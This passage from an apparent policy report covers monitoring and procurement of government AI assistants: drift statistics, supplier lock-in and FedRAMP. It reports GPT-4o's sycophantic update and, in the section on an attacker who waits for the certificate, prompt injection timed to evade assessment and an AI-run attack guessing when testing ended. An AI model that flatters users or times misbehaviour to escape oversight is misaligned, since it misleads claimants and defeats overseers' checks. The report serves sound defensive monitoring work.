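Whether a monitor detects a change can also depend on which interface it tests. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports how strongly Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web, its average endorsement score rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks in late 2025, with no documented change of version. On the developer interface, the average stayed at about 25, so a monitor that tested only that interface would have missed the change.

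Sudden jumps like this are easier to detect than slow decline. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on one scientific task for 18 months and traced a large one-day jump in error to an endpoint change in November 2024. A monthly check would have found that jump, but a benefits office could have received bad answers for up to a month before then.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

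Suppliers can fail to notice a change in how their own products behave. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

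OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, before launch, the update generally looked good in offline evaluations and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

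A sentinel set of only factual questions would probably have missed this too. An assistant with the same fault could state the income limit correctly, then agree with a claimant who wrongly insists that her overtime doesn't count. The set therefore needs some conversations in which the user disputes a correct answer.

OpenAI also found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The model and its uses had both changed, and each change made the other more dangerous. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected it to be subtle. Requiring suppliers to give notice of material changes is of limited help when they misjudge which changes are material.

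Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter delays, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Meanwhile it had introduced a caching bug, and in mid-April it instructed the tool to be less wordy, which made it write worse code.

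Each fault reached different users at different times, and none affected the developer interface. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Three infrastructure bugs had similarly degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, affecting one in six requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that those problems had also looked like normal variation at first.

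In the Claude Code case, complaints revealed the problem before the company's evaluations did, so an agency would be unwise to assume that the supplier will notice problems first.

### A monitoring routine

The benefits department could do the following:

1. Record a baseline. Run the sentinel set several times without changing anything, to learn how much the answers vary on their own. Have caseworkers grade a sample of the first real answers. Write down the settings and the grading rules so that someone else could repeat the exercise.
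2. Rerun the sentinel set every week, and after any notice of a change, through the same website that claimants use. Where the department controls upgrades, it should also run the set on the new version before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update if it falls short of set standards.
3. Label a random sample of real cases every month, which means having a caseworker mark each answer right or wrong. The sample has to be random, because if caseworkers review only the answers that drew complaints, the error rate will depend on who complains.
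4. Break the results down by language, as in the entry test, and also by type of benefit and age.
5. Log complaints with the date and the version in use, and count them per 1,000 conversations so that growing use doesn't look like a fault. Many errors will never appear here, since a claimant who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.
6. Assign a named person, with a deputy, to act on an alarm within a fixed time. That person should first look for the cause. If sentinel scores have dropped, the supplier is the likeliest source. If they haven't, the next things to check are recent rule changes and the mix of questions.

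Caseworkers have to compare each answer with something outside the assistant's own records, such as the rulebook. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this point in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If a good run and a bad run leave identical records, no monitor that reads only those records can classify both correctly. Their example is a fabricated citation, which looks real until someone searches for the paper.

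A cheaper automatic check can run between the weekly tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that sends 800 very short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compares the spread of answers with a baseline. In trials, the service detected a new model, new hosting software or a compressed copy of the model on the next round, but it took 18 rounds to detect a small change to the setting that controls randomness. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

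Most of the researchers work for the organisation that runs the service, so they have an interest in its success. In their results, one host of the open model Kimi K2 was so unstable that nearly every round set off an alarm, while the model's own developer had none. This kind of check detects change but doesn't measure whether the answers are worse, so it is best used to trigger an early run of the sentinel set.

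### What a sentinel set can miss

Comparing results on a sentinel set question by question is a more sensitive test for change than comparing totals. Suppose the assistant got 288 of 300 questions right at the baseline and gets 279 right now. If the department treats these as two separate samples, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 5% of the time. A question-by-question comparison might show that 12 answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, flips in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of 12 or more of the 15 going from right to wrong would be only 1.8%.

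Some answers flip between runs even when the model has not changed, so the baseline needs repeated runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls comparing a model with itself a null test and notes that in the 2023 comparison, repeating questions to the same GPT versions produced different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

Kaplan also found that a model's reasoning can hide drift. He trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. One could reason before answering. With reasoning on, it answered like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. The drift was also concentrated in certain traits, including compliance with harmful requests, and a single overall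 score would not have shown it.

Kaplan used small models and deliberately spoiled them, so the effect may be weaker in a commercial product. But the Claude Code episode shows that suppliers turn reasoning down to save time. The department should run part of its sentinel set at the lowest reasoning setting it might use, and report the results for each kind of question separately.

If another AI model grades the answers, its grading can drift too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the severity of AI essay graders shifted with each of five version changes, in no consistent direction. A stricter grader would make an unchanged assistant look worse. The department should keep the same version of the grader as long as it can and, when it has to switch, use the new one to regrade the stored baseline answers.

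Test questions also become less reliable if they end up in training data. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) therefore recommends adding fresh questions to a frozen set. The frozen questions keep the comparison with the baseline fair. If the assistant improves on them but not on the fresh ones, the supplier may have trained it on the frozen questions.

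### How many real answers to label

Suppose that at the baseline, caseworkers find a serious error, one that could cost a claimant money, in 4% of real answers, and the department wants to know if this rises to 6%. At 10,000 answers a month, that rise would mean 200 more people misled each month. A fault that affects only some requests could easily cause it. If the fault hit 16% of requests, the share affected at the peak of Anthropic's 2025 bugs, and quadrupled the error rate in those, the overall rate would rise to about 6%.

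The department must accept some risk of a false alarm and some risk of missing a real change. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. This gives a 5% chance of an alarm if the rate is still 4%, and an 80% chance of one if it has risen to 6%. The number of labelled cases needed is:

n = [1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)]² ÷ (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 680

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. The department would raise the alarm if it found 36 or more errors in 680 answers. An unchanged assistant would average 27 errors, and one with a 6% error rate would average 41.

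Halving the rise that the department wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases it must check. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 190 cases, a rise to 6% takes about 680, and a rise to 5% takes about 2,560. At ten minutes per answer, one caseworker would need nearly three weeks to check 680 cases.

The formula assumes that the department knows the 4% exactly. If that figure comes from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1,470 cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so ten questions from one claimant provide less information than ten from different claimants.

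Changes that affect only a small group are even harder to detect. If 10% of claimants write in Spanish, a random sample of 680 will contain about 68 Spanish answers. The Spanish error rate would have to nearly triple, to about 11%, before one month's sample had an 80% chance of revealing the increase. The department can label more Spanish answers than a random sample would include and give each one less weight in the overall figure.

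### Checking every month without constant false alarms

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for a single test, but the risk accumulates over repeated tests. If nothing changes all year, twelve independent monthly tests have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one false alarm. If the department tests four separate groups every month, or 48 tests a year, the chance rises to 91%. A list-keeper that ran monthly tests on 100 unchanged systems would get about 60 false alarms a year, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

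The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. If each monthly test has a false-alarm risk of about 0.4% (5% divided by twelve), the risk for the year stays below 5%. But the department would then need about 1,280 labelled cases a month to keep the same power.

Sequential tests pool the evidence from all the cases so far, so the department can check the result after every case without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. In one version, the department keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time a caseworker labels an answer right or wrong, the department multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 6% error rate divided by its probability at 4%. The multiplier is 0.06 ÷ 0.04, or 1.5, for a wrong answer and 0.94 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.98, for a right one. The department raises the alarm if the score reaches 20.

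If the true error rate is 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 0.979, which is exactly 1 before rounding. The score therefore doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, or 5%. That limit holds for the whole life of the system, however often anyone checks the score. If the error rate is 6% from the start, the alarm comes after about 700 cases on average, only slightly more than the 680 needed for a single test.

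This test is slow to detect a decline if the assistant has first worked well for a long time. With 300 labelled cases a month and a steady 4% error rate, the score will typically fall below one millionth within a year. If the assistant then got worse, it would take more than 3,000 further cases just to bring the score back to 1.

A related method called CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. It would detect the rise to 6% after roughly 500 cases on average, or in under two months at 300 cases a month. But the department loses the lifetime guarantee and should expect a false alarm about once every 5,000 cases, or roughly every year and a half. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a benefits office.

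### The argument from digital health

Medicine has the same problem with AI that reads scans or predicts which patients will get worse. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes such tools before hospitals can buy them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The figure doesn't show how many tools got worse, or how many hospitals monitor them without a plan from the maker. But it suggests that a demanding entry check doesn't by itself lead to later monitoring.

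Dolin and colleagues object that hospital monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and tends to rely on average performance. By the time doctors notice a decline, it may already have hurt patients. The researchers want monitoring to use tests with stated error rates, and to check separately whether the patients or their data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin. Checking for a fall in performance requires labels, while checking for changes in patients or data often doesn't.

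They also distinguish between a drop from baseline performance and a drop below a fixed minimum. For example, a tool whose accuracy drops from 99% to 95% still meets a 90% standard, but a hospital would want to know what happened. Another test checks whether errors have become concentrated in a particular group, such as older patients, even if the average hasn't changed.

They consider three alternatives:

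- Continual learning updates the model as new cases arrive, so it can adapt quickly. But it needs frequent labels, can react to random noise, and changes the model so often that nobody can say which version a regulator approved. Under a certificate like the benefits assistant's, every update would end the approval.
- Bayesian change-point detection keeps a running probability that a change has occurred. It expresses uncertainty well, but it depends on reliable prior estimates that hospitals rarely have. It also indicates when a change happened without showing which patients it affected.
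- Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers for each case, and a monitor can watch for those sets getting larger. It makes few assumptions about the data, but one of them is that the order of cases doesn't matter, which is often false in a hospital. The warning also tends to come after performance has already fallen.

Dolin and colleagues conclude that hypothesis tests are the soundest foundation because they control error rates, need only modest labelling and give results regulators can interpret. Their argument is good but slightly too favourable to their own approach. The tests assume that cases within each period are independent, so a cluster of similar patients would make them less reliable too.

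The paper explicitly excludes large language models. Its performance test carries over easily, since a caseworker can mark a chatbot's answer right or wrong just as a doctor can mark a diagnosis. Looking for a change in the data first and testing performance if there is one, as the paper does, makes sense if the model stays fixed. But when a supplier can change the model while claimants keep asking the same questions, the department has to check performance even if the incoming data look normal.

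### An attacker who waits for the certificate

The methods so far are designed to detect changes that nobody has timed to avoid detection. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Inderjeet Singh, 2026) examines an attacker who waits until an AI system is certified before attacking it. The attacker can tamper with what the system reads, for instance by planting instructions in the results its tools return. Because the attacker does nothing during the assessment, the system passes or fails exactly as an untouched one would.

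The result depends on four conditions:

- Until certification, everything the assessor can observe has the same statistical pattern as it would without an attacker.
- The attacker can tell when the assessor has issued the certificate.
- The certificate is irrevocable, and nobody inspects the system afterwards.
- The attacker keeps the ability to interfere.

Under these conditions, Singh proves that better testing can't remove the risk. Suppose the certificate allows H uninspected tasks, an untouched system passes with probability at least 1 − γ, and the attack raises the rate of harmful events from p to v. The attacker can then cause at least H × (v − p) × (1 − γ) extra harmful events on average. With 1,000 tasks, a rise from 4% to 30% and a 95% chance of certification, this comes to 247 extra events (1,000 × 0.26 × 0.95). The number of test questions doesn't appear in the formula. A scheme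 could reduce the total only by certifying fewer good systems, limiting the attacker's access or continuing to inspect.

Singh tried this on a simulated banking assistant, and all 48 assessments ended in certification. Afterwards, the assistant violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks when it was attacked. In unattacked runs starting from the same histories, it committed no violations in the 191 that finished.

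Keeping the certification date secret may not help much. In another experiment, an AI model controlled the attack and received only noisy hints about whether the assessment was over. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that certification had already happened during the assessment and a 74% chance afterwards. The hints' effect on the number of violations was less certain. Secrecy may not even be possible for a government list, since anyone can read the date on a published certificate.

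Most drift involves no such attacker, and none of the changes at OpenAI or Anthropic described above meets these conditions. The result matters most for agents that read web pages or email, where outsiders can plant instructions. It is also a strong argument against testing a model once and not monitoring it afterward.

Singh proposes a sequential monitor that can permanently revoke the certificate. It resembles the running score above, but averages over many possible error rates instead of using only 6%. The simple score tends to fall at any error rate below about 4.9%, so an attacker who held the rate at 4.5% would have about a three-in-four chance of never setting off the alarm, however long the system ran. A slow, unintentional decline in performance could also go undetected. Including rates closer to 4% removes most of this blind spot, though a very small rise still takes a long time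 to detect.

Singh tested the monitor against an attacker who knew its rule and could see the current score. Violations fell from 12 to 3.8 per 24-task run, and there were no false alarms in the 48 runs without an attack. Part of the improvement came from stopping the system early, after it had completed about 12 tasks on average. The violation rate per completed task fell from 50% to about 31%.

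The monitor also depends on trustworthy labels, and it can't undo what happened before the alarm. A benefits department can write to claimants who received bad advice, but an agent that can send payments may have emptied an account by the time the score reaches 20. The operator of such an agent also needs to limit what the agent can do without a person's approval.

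## Keeping the ability to change supplier

A monitoring alarm is of little use to the benefits department if the department can't manage without the assistant. It might learn that errors have risen and still be running the same assistant a year later, because claimants rely on it and no replacement is ready. Default access makes this more likely because an agency can start using a product long before it has worked out how to stop using it.

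### How an easy start leads to a costly exit

An agency can become locked in to a supplier without anyone choosing it. The first products on an approved list get the first orders, because agencies with deadlines buy what is already available. A very low introductory price then removes the usual reason to compare suppliers. Once the product is in use, programmers connect it to the agency's files and adjust prompts to suit it, and caseworkers learn which questions it handles well. Much of this work has to be redone if the agency changes supplier.

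Habit alone can tie an agency to a supplier. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who wrote about voluntary testing, has also studied the cheap federal AI deals. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports her view that these deals already tie agencies to one product through behaviour, though they may not do so technically. She told a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects.

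Finally, removing a widely used product from the list disrupts many agencies at once, so those agencies have good reason to argue for keeping it. The list-keeper therefore finds it hardest to withdraw approval from the products whose failure would do the most harm.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) similarly argues that subsidised prices can tie commercial customers to an AI supplier while business relationships are forming, and that switching costs can then keep them there even after better alternatives appear.

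Expensive certification also makes it harder to change supplier because it leaves fewer rivals to switch to. Suppose agencies spend $10 million a year on benefits assistants, and suppliers keep 20% of that, or $2 million, as profit before paying for certification. If suppliers share the sales equally, up to 20 can cover a certification cost of $100,000 a year each, but only four can cover $500,000. In practice a few suppliers usually take most of the sales, as on G-Cloud, so small ones would drop out at a lower certification cost. The FedRAMP cost estimates that GAO collected vary too widely to show how many rivals the programme has kept out.

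### Five years of questions about GCC High

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. FedRAMP authorized GCC High without getting the information it had asked for, according to a ProPublica investigation based on internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

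Agencies could review a cloud product themselves, using FedRAMP's standards, and deploy it while FedRAMP's own review was pending. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. The approval also put the product on FedRAMP's Marketplace as "in process", where other agencies could see it before FedRAMP's reviewers had started their review.

The file arrived in April 2020, and the reviewers quickly noticed that it lacked data flow diagrams, which show how data travels between servers and where it is encrypted. Microsoft said that drawing them for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where the data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft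 sent back never had the detail they wanted. According to a former reviewer, the assessors Microsoft had hired also expressed doubts in private, though one of the firms says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process for GCC High and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorization. Agencies kept using the product. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, backed a Microsoft representative's argument that FedRAMP should accept the reviews already done. Her department could not easily stop using GCC High, and she would have been the responsible official if hackers had broken into it after FedRAMP refused authorization. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was no connection.

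By 2024 other agencies had followed the Justice Department. Defence contractors such as Boeing had bought GCC High too, because the Pentagon required their cloud products to meet FedRAMP's standards and Microsoft marketed it as meeting them. Some contractors now worried that they were breaking their contracts.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review that summer with a different team. The team reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But it noted in its summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H", and judged it better value to approve the product with conditions. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, and attached a report warning agencies that the product carried unknown risks.

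Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and fixed problems where possible. It also says that FedRAMP never passed on the 2024 team's criticisms, and that it has since met the conditions. John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, conceded that the drawings were always missing something but blamed the lack of a standard for them. That is a fair complaint, because a certifier should publish what it expects before anyone applies. It is a weaker excuse for the later years, when Microsoft had the template. Former reviewers also said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

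ProPublica does not report a breach of GCC High, and the Justice Department considered it an improvement on the government's old data centres. The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell how secure it was. Refusing it on those grounds in 2020 would have inconvenienced one department, but four years later a refusal would have disrupted several agencies and part of the defence industry.

In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had used engineers in China to service department systems, despite the department's ban on foreign staff. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan did not mention these engineers, but says it had told the department about them before 2020. It has ended the practice.

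### What happened when the $1 offers ended

GSA negotiated its 2025 AI deals under OneGov, a programme that uses the government's combined buying power to get better terms. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. The low prices then began to expire, and USAi started charging at about the same time.

| Product | Introductory price | When it ended | What came next |
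|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | September 30, 2026 | Half-price usage until December 31, 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | End of October 2026 | 40% off usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Due to end November 15, 2026 | GSA had given no details by October 27 |
| USAi | Free | By September 2, 2026 | A platform fee plus usage costs |

*OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*), then followed OpenAI in charging for usage. The old Claude price was nominal, though reports from the autumn give it as $1 per user and FedScoop's August report implied $1 per agency.

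A hypothetical agency with 5,000 employees, each using $10 worth of ChatGPT a month at full price, would have paid $1 under the old deal. At half price, its bill would be $300,000 a year. If the discount and the fee waiver both lapse after 2028, the bill would rise to $1.5 million a year, including $900,000 for the user fee.

A jump from $1 to $300,000 doesn't by itself prove lock-in. Running a language model costs money every time someone uses it, so no supplier could have charged $1 forever. GSA presented the first deals as a way to try the technology before a longer purchase. The new deals have no minimum order, which makes it easy to stop, and they give new and existing customers the same discount. A supplier exploiting locked-in customers would more likely offer newcomers a better price. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports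 that private companies have also moved rapidly from charging per user to charging for usage.

Tillipman argues that the leverage agencies had during the promotion "will not survive renewal". Federal purchasing rules already warn against bids below cost. A supplier that makes such a bid may hope to recover the loss once the buyer depends on it. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares the AI offers with "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks earlier in the decade, and concludes that those upgrades were not really free. Usage pricing also makes budgets hard to plan, because a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

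An employee who can't imagine working without a chatbot may still be happy to use a different one. Such dependence strengthens AI companies as a group but doesn't protect any one of them from its rivals. An auditor looking for lock-in should find out how many agencies changed supplier when a rival's offer became cheaper or better, and what switching cost them. GSA does not appear to have published either figure. So far the price changes look more like ordinary pricing than lock-in, but the next renewals will be a better test because agencies will have had more time to build around these products.

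USAi makes agencies less dependent on any one model supplier, because they can switch between models without buying each one separately, but it makes them more dependent on GSA. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, says that the platform spares agencies months of approval work and handles "most of the boring work". An agency that leaves USAi would have to do that work itself, which gives GSA some room to raise the fee.

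### How agencies removed Claude

The 2026 break with Anthropic is a rare example of many agencies leaving one supplier at once. It began as a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, such as the Pentagon, that were already using it. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

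The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what agencies did next. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately. By the end of the following week, the models were also off the Treasury's systems. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile paused work that used Anthropic's models.

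On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This was sensible advice, but the department would have been better off working this out before it adopted Claude. The court record shows how quickly agencies cut off access, but it is poor evidence of how well their work continued without Claude, because an agency can block a website in minutes even if it needs months to replace what staff did there.

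The Pentagon moved off Claude more slowly. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the move was about two-thirds complete, and MeriTalk reported a final deadline of September 29. OpenAI's models and Gemini were replacing Claude on classified networks, and Michael said the disruption was minimal. But he wrote the memo that justified excluding Anthropic, so he had an interest in describing the move as smooth. The last third may also have been the hardest. The government does not appear to have published what any of this cost.

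The Pentagon's exit was easier than another agency's might be, partly because Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon's systems also ran fixed copies of the models that Anthropic could not change or shut down, so the old system could keep running while engineers prepared the new one. An agency that uses a model on the supplier's own servers doesn't have that protection.

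The courts then reached different conclusions about the exclusion. Judge Rita Lin, who had paused it in March, ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had unlawfully stopped using its products. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the vote was two to one and the case concerned a different law, a 2018 act on government supply chain security.

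Civilian agencies could meanwhile return to Claude. GSA announced the new Claude discount a month after the appeals ruling, and FedScoop reported that Health and Human Services had given Anthropic a sole-source award, which is made without competing bids. An agency that deleted its Claude prompts and test results in March would have had to recreate them. Anyone leaving a supplier should archive the old setup, since the reason for leaving may not last.

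The episode shows that agencies can leave a major AI supplier quickly when the president orders it. They could still be locked in if they would not leave by choice, when someone has to justify the cost.

### When switching is worth the cost

Suppose a rival offers the benefits department an equally good assistant for $200,000 less a year on a three-year contract, saving $600,000 in total. If moving costs $700,000, the department would lose $100,000 by switching, so it stays with its current supplier. Preparation that cuts the cost of moving to $300,000 would let it switch and come out $300,000 ahead.

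The figures below show how preparation might reduce the cost. They are invented.

| Part of the move | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and connections to other software | $250,000 | $90,000 |
| Testing and certifying the new system | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Extracting and converting data | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Running both systems during the change | $100,000 | $40,000 |
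| Retraining staff | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $700,000 | $300,000 |

The department has to pay for preparation before it knows whether a better offer will come. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this rival appears, a 10% chance that the department has to leave for some other reason, such as a government order, and a 40% chance that neither happens. Preparation is worth $300,000 in the first case, because the department can take the offer, and $400,000 in the second, the difference between the two moving costs. The expected value is 0.5 × $300,000 + 0.1 × $400,000, or $190,000. The department should prepare if it can do so for less than that.

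A lower moving cost can benefit the department even if it never changes supplier. If moving costs $700,000, the current supplier can charge up to about $233,000 a year more than the rival before leaving would save the department money. If moving costs $300,000, that limit falls to $100,000. A supplier that knows the department is ready to leave would then have to halve the $200,000 price gap to keep the contract.

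The same calculation applies when the rival is safer. Suppose it charges the same price but makes serious errors in 3% of answers, compared with 4% for the current assistant. At 10,000 answers a month, switching would prevent 3,600 serious errors over three years. The department would pay about $194 for each error prevented if it had not prepared to switch, and about $83 if it had. Many officials would approve the switch at $83 per error but hesitate at $194.

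If 25 agencies each had to spend $700,000 to change supplier, removing one product from the list would cost them $17.5 million in total. Preparation would reduce that to $7.5 million, which is still a lot but less likely to stop a list-keeper from acting on a serious fault.

### Preparing to leave before signing

The cheapest way to prepare for a change of supplier is to keep everything the next supplier would need in the agency's own storage. For the benefits assistant, this means the prompts, the original documents, the conversation logs and the answers that caseworkers have graded. The sentinel set is especially valuable because the department can run it on a rival's product in a day. Prompts often still need adjusting for a new model, and the search index may have to be rebuilt from the documents. Staff also need a way to export their saved projects, or they will resist the move for the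 reason Tillipman gave.

The agency also needs a second supplier whose model it has tested on its own work. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that OPM keeps access to four AI tools. This helps with general office work, where staff who lose one chatbot can open another, but helps less with a configured system, which may fail unexpectedly when its underlying model changes. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this. A general benchmark would probably not have revealed the problem.

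The certificate covers one exact configuration, so the backup needs its own. The department can save money by testing both products at the same time on the same new questions. It should also check that the two are independent, because two resellers may offer the same model, and two different models may run in the same company's cloud.

Once a year, the department could run the assistant on the backup for a day, with caseworkers checking the answers. Staff should record how many hours the change took and what broke. This would replace the guesses in the table above with measurements and show whether the instructions still work after their author has left.

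The GCC High case is the best argument for also barring agencies from using a product in production before it is approved. One objection is that reviews are slow and staff won't wait. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. A small pilot can ease this pressure if it has a fixed end date, a limit on users, and no role in a service the public depends on. The certifier also needs a deadline. If FedRAMP had been required to approve or reject the product within six months, Microsoft would have had to produce the diagrams or lose the sale, and the Justice Department would have known the decision before the end of 2020.

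Contract terms have to come before adoption, while the supplier still wants the sale. The White House budget office gave agencies guidance on this in memorandum M-25-22 (2025). It tells them to consider data portability and long-term interoperability so that they don't become dependent on one vendor, and to protect themselves through terms on matters such as knowledge transfer and clear pricing. GSA says its new agreement with OpenAI supports the memorandum. The lack of a minimum order does help an agency leave, but the terms that GSA announced don't mention exporting data or help with a move. An agency can ask for these in its own order:

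- The price after any introductory period, or a formula for calculating it.
- An export of all prompts, settings, documents and logs in a common format, within 30 days of a request and at no extra charge.
- Continued service at the existing price for six months after the agency gives notice.
- The right to show its test results to other suppliers.

GSA has also written a standard AI clause that covers notice and suspension, among other things. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies could use the clause immediately, before formal rulemaking. The clause reportedly caps a supplier's liability for decommissioning (taking a system out of use) at 25%. An agency should check what the percentage applies to in its own contract. If it applies to the contract price, a supplier with a $400,000 contract would owe at most $100,000. The benefits department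 would then have to pay at least $600,000 itself for an unprepared move, or $200,000 for a prepared one. It would probably have to pay more, because decommissioning doesn't include certifying the new system or retraining staff.

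## Choosing and paying the assessors

A list-keeper finds it hard to remove a product once many agencies use it, so the first assessment has to be honest as well as competent. That depends partly on who chooses the assessor and who pays. Governments have tried four arrangements, and the table gives a rough judgement of how well each would suit an AI product.

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Access | Cost |
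|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier attests for itself | None, apart from the legal risk of lying | Knows the product well, but perhaps not the agency's work | Complete | Lowest |
| Supplier hires an assessor | Weak, because the supplier can hire someone else next time | Good where specialist firms exist | Whatever the supplier agrees to show | Falls on each supplier, and hardest on small ones |
| List-keeper assigns an assessor and pays from a common fund | Stronger, because the supplier controls neither the choice nor the fee | The same firms | Needs a rule that suppliers must cooperate | The same work plus administration, shared among suppliers or taxpayers |
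| Government laboratory | Strong against suppliers, weaker against politicians | Can use classified information, but competes with AI companies for staff | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Falls on taxpayers, with long queues if the laboratory is small |

Self-attestation is good enough for products that can do little harm, such as a tool for drafting memos. Suppliers and their staff can face prosecution for lying to win government money. ProPublica reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security. Prosecutors say she also told colleagues to conceal the state of the system during demonstrations for Accenture's outside assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself. If the allegations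 are true, even independent assessors saw a staged version of the product.

### Doubts that assessors raised in private

Under FedRAMP, a cloud company chooses and pays its own assessor, which must be a firm that FedRAMP has approved. An assessor that writes a harsh report may therefore lose a client. FedRAMP recognised this risk and, according to ProPublica, encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with the client or put in the official report.

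Microsoft hired Coalfire to assess its product GCC High, then replaced it with Kratos. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a sufficient assessment. The product was later authorized even though FedRAMP's questions were still unanswered.

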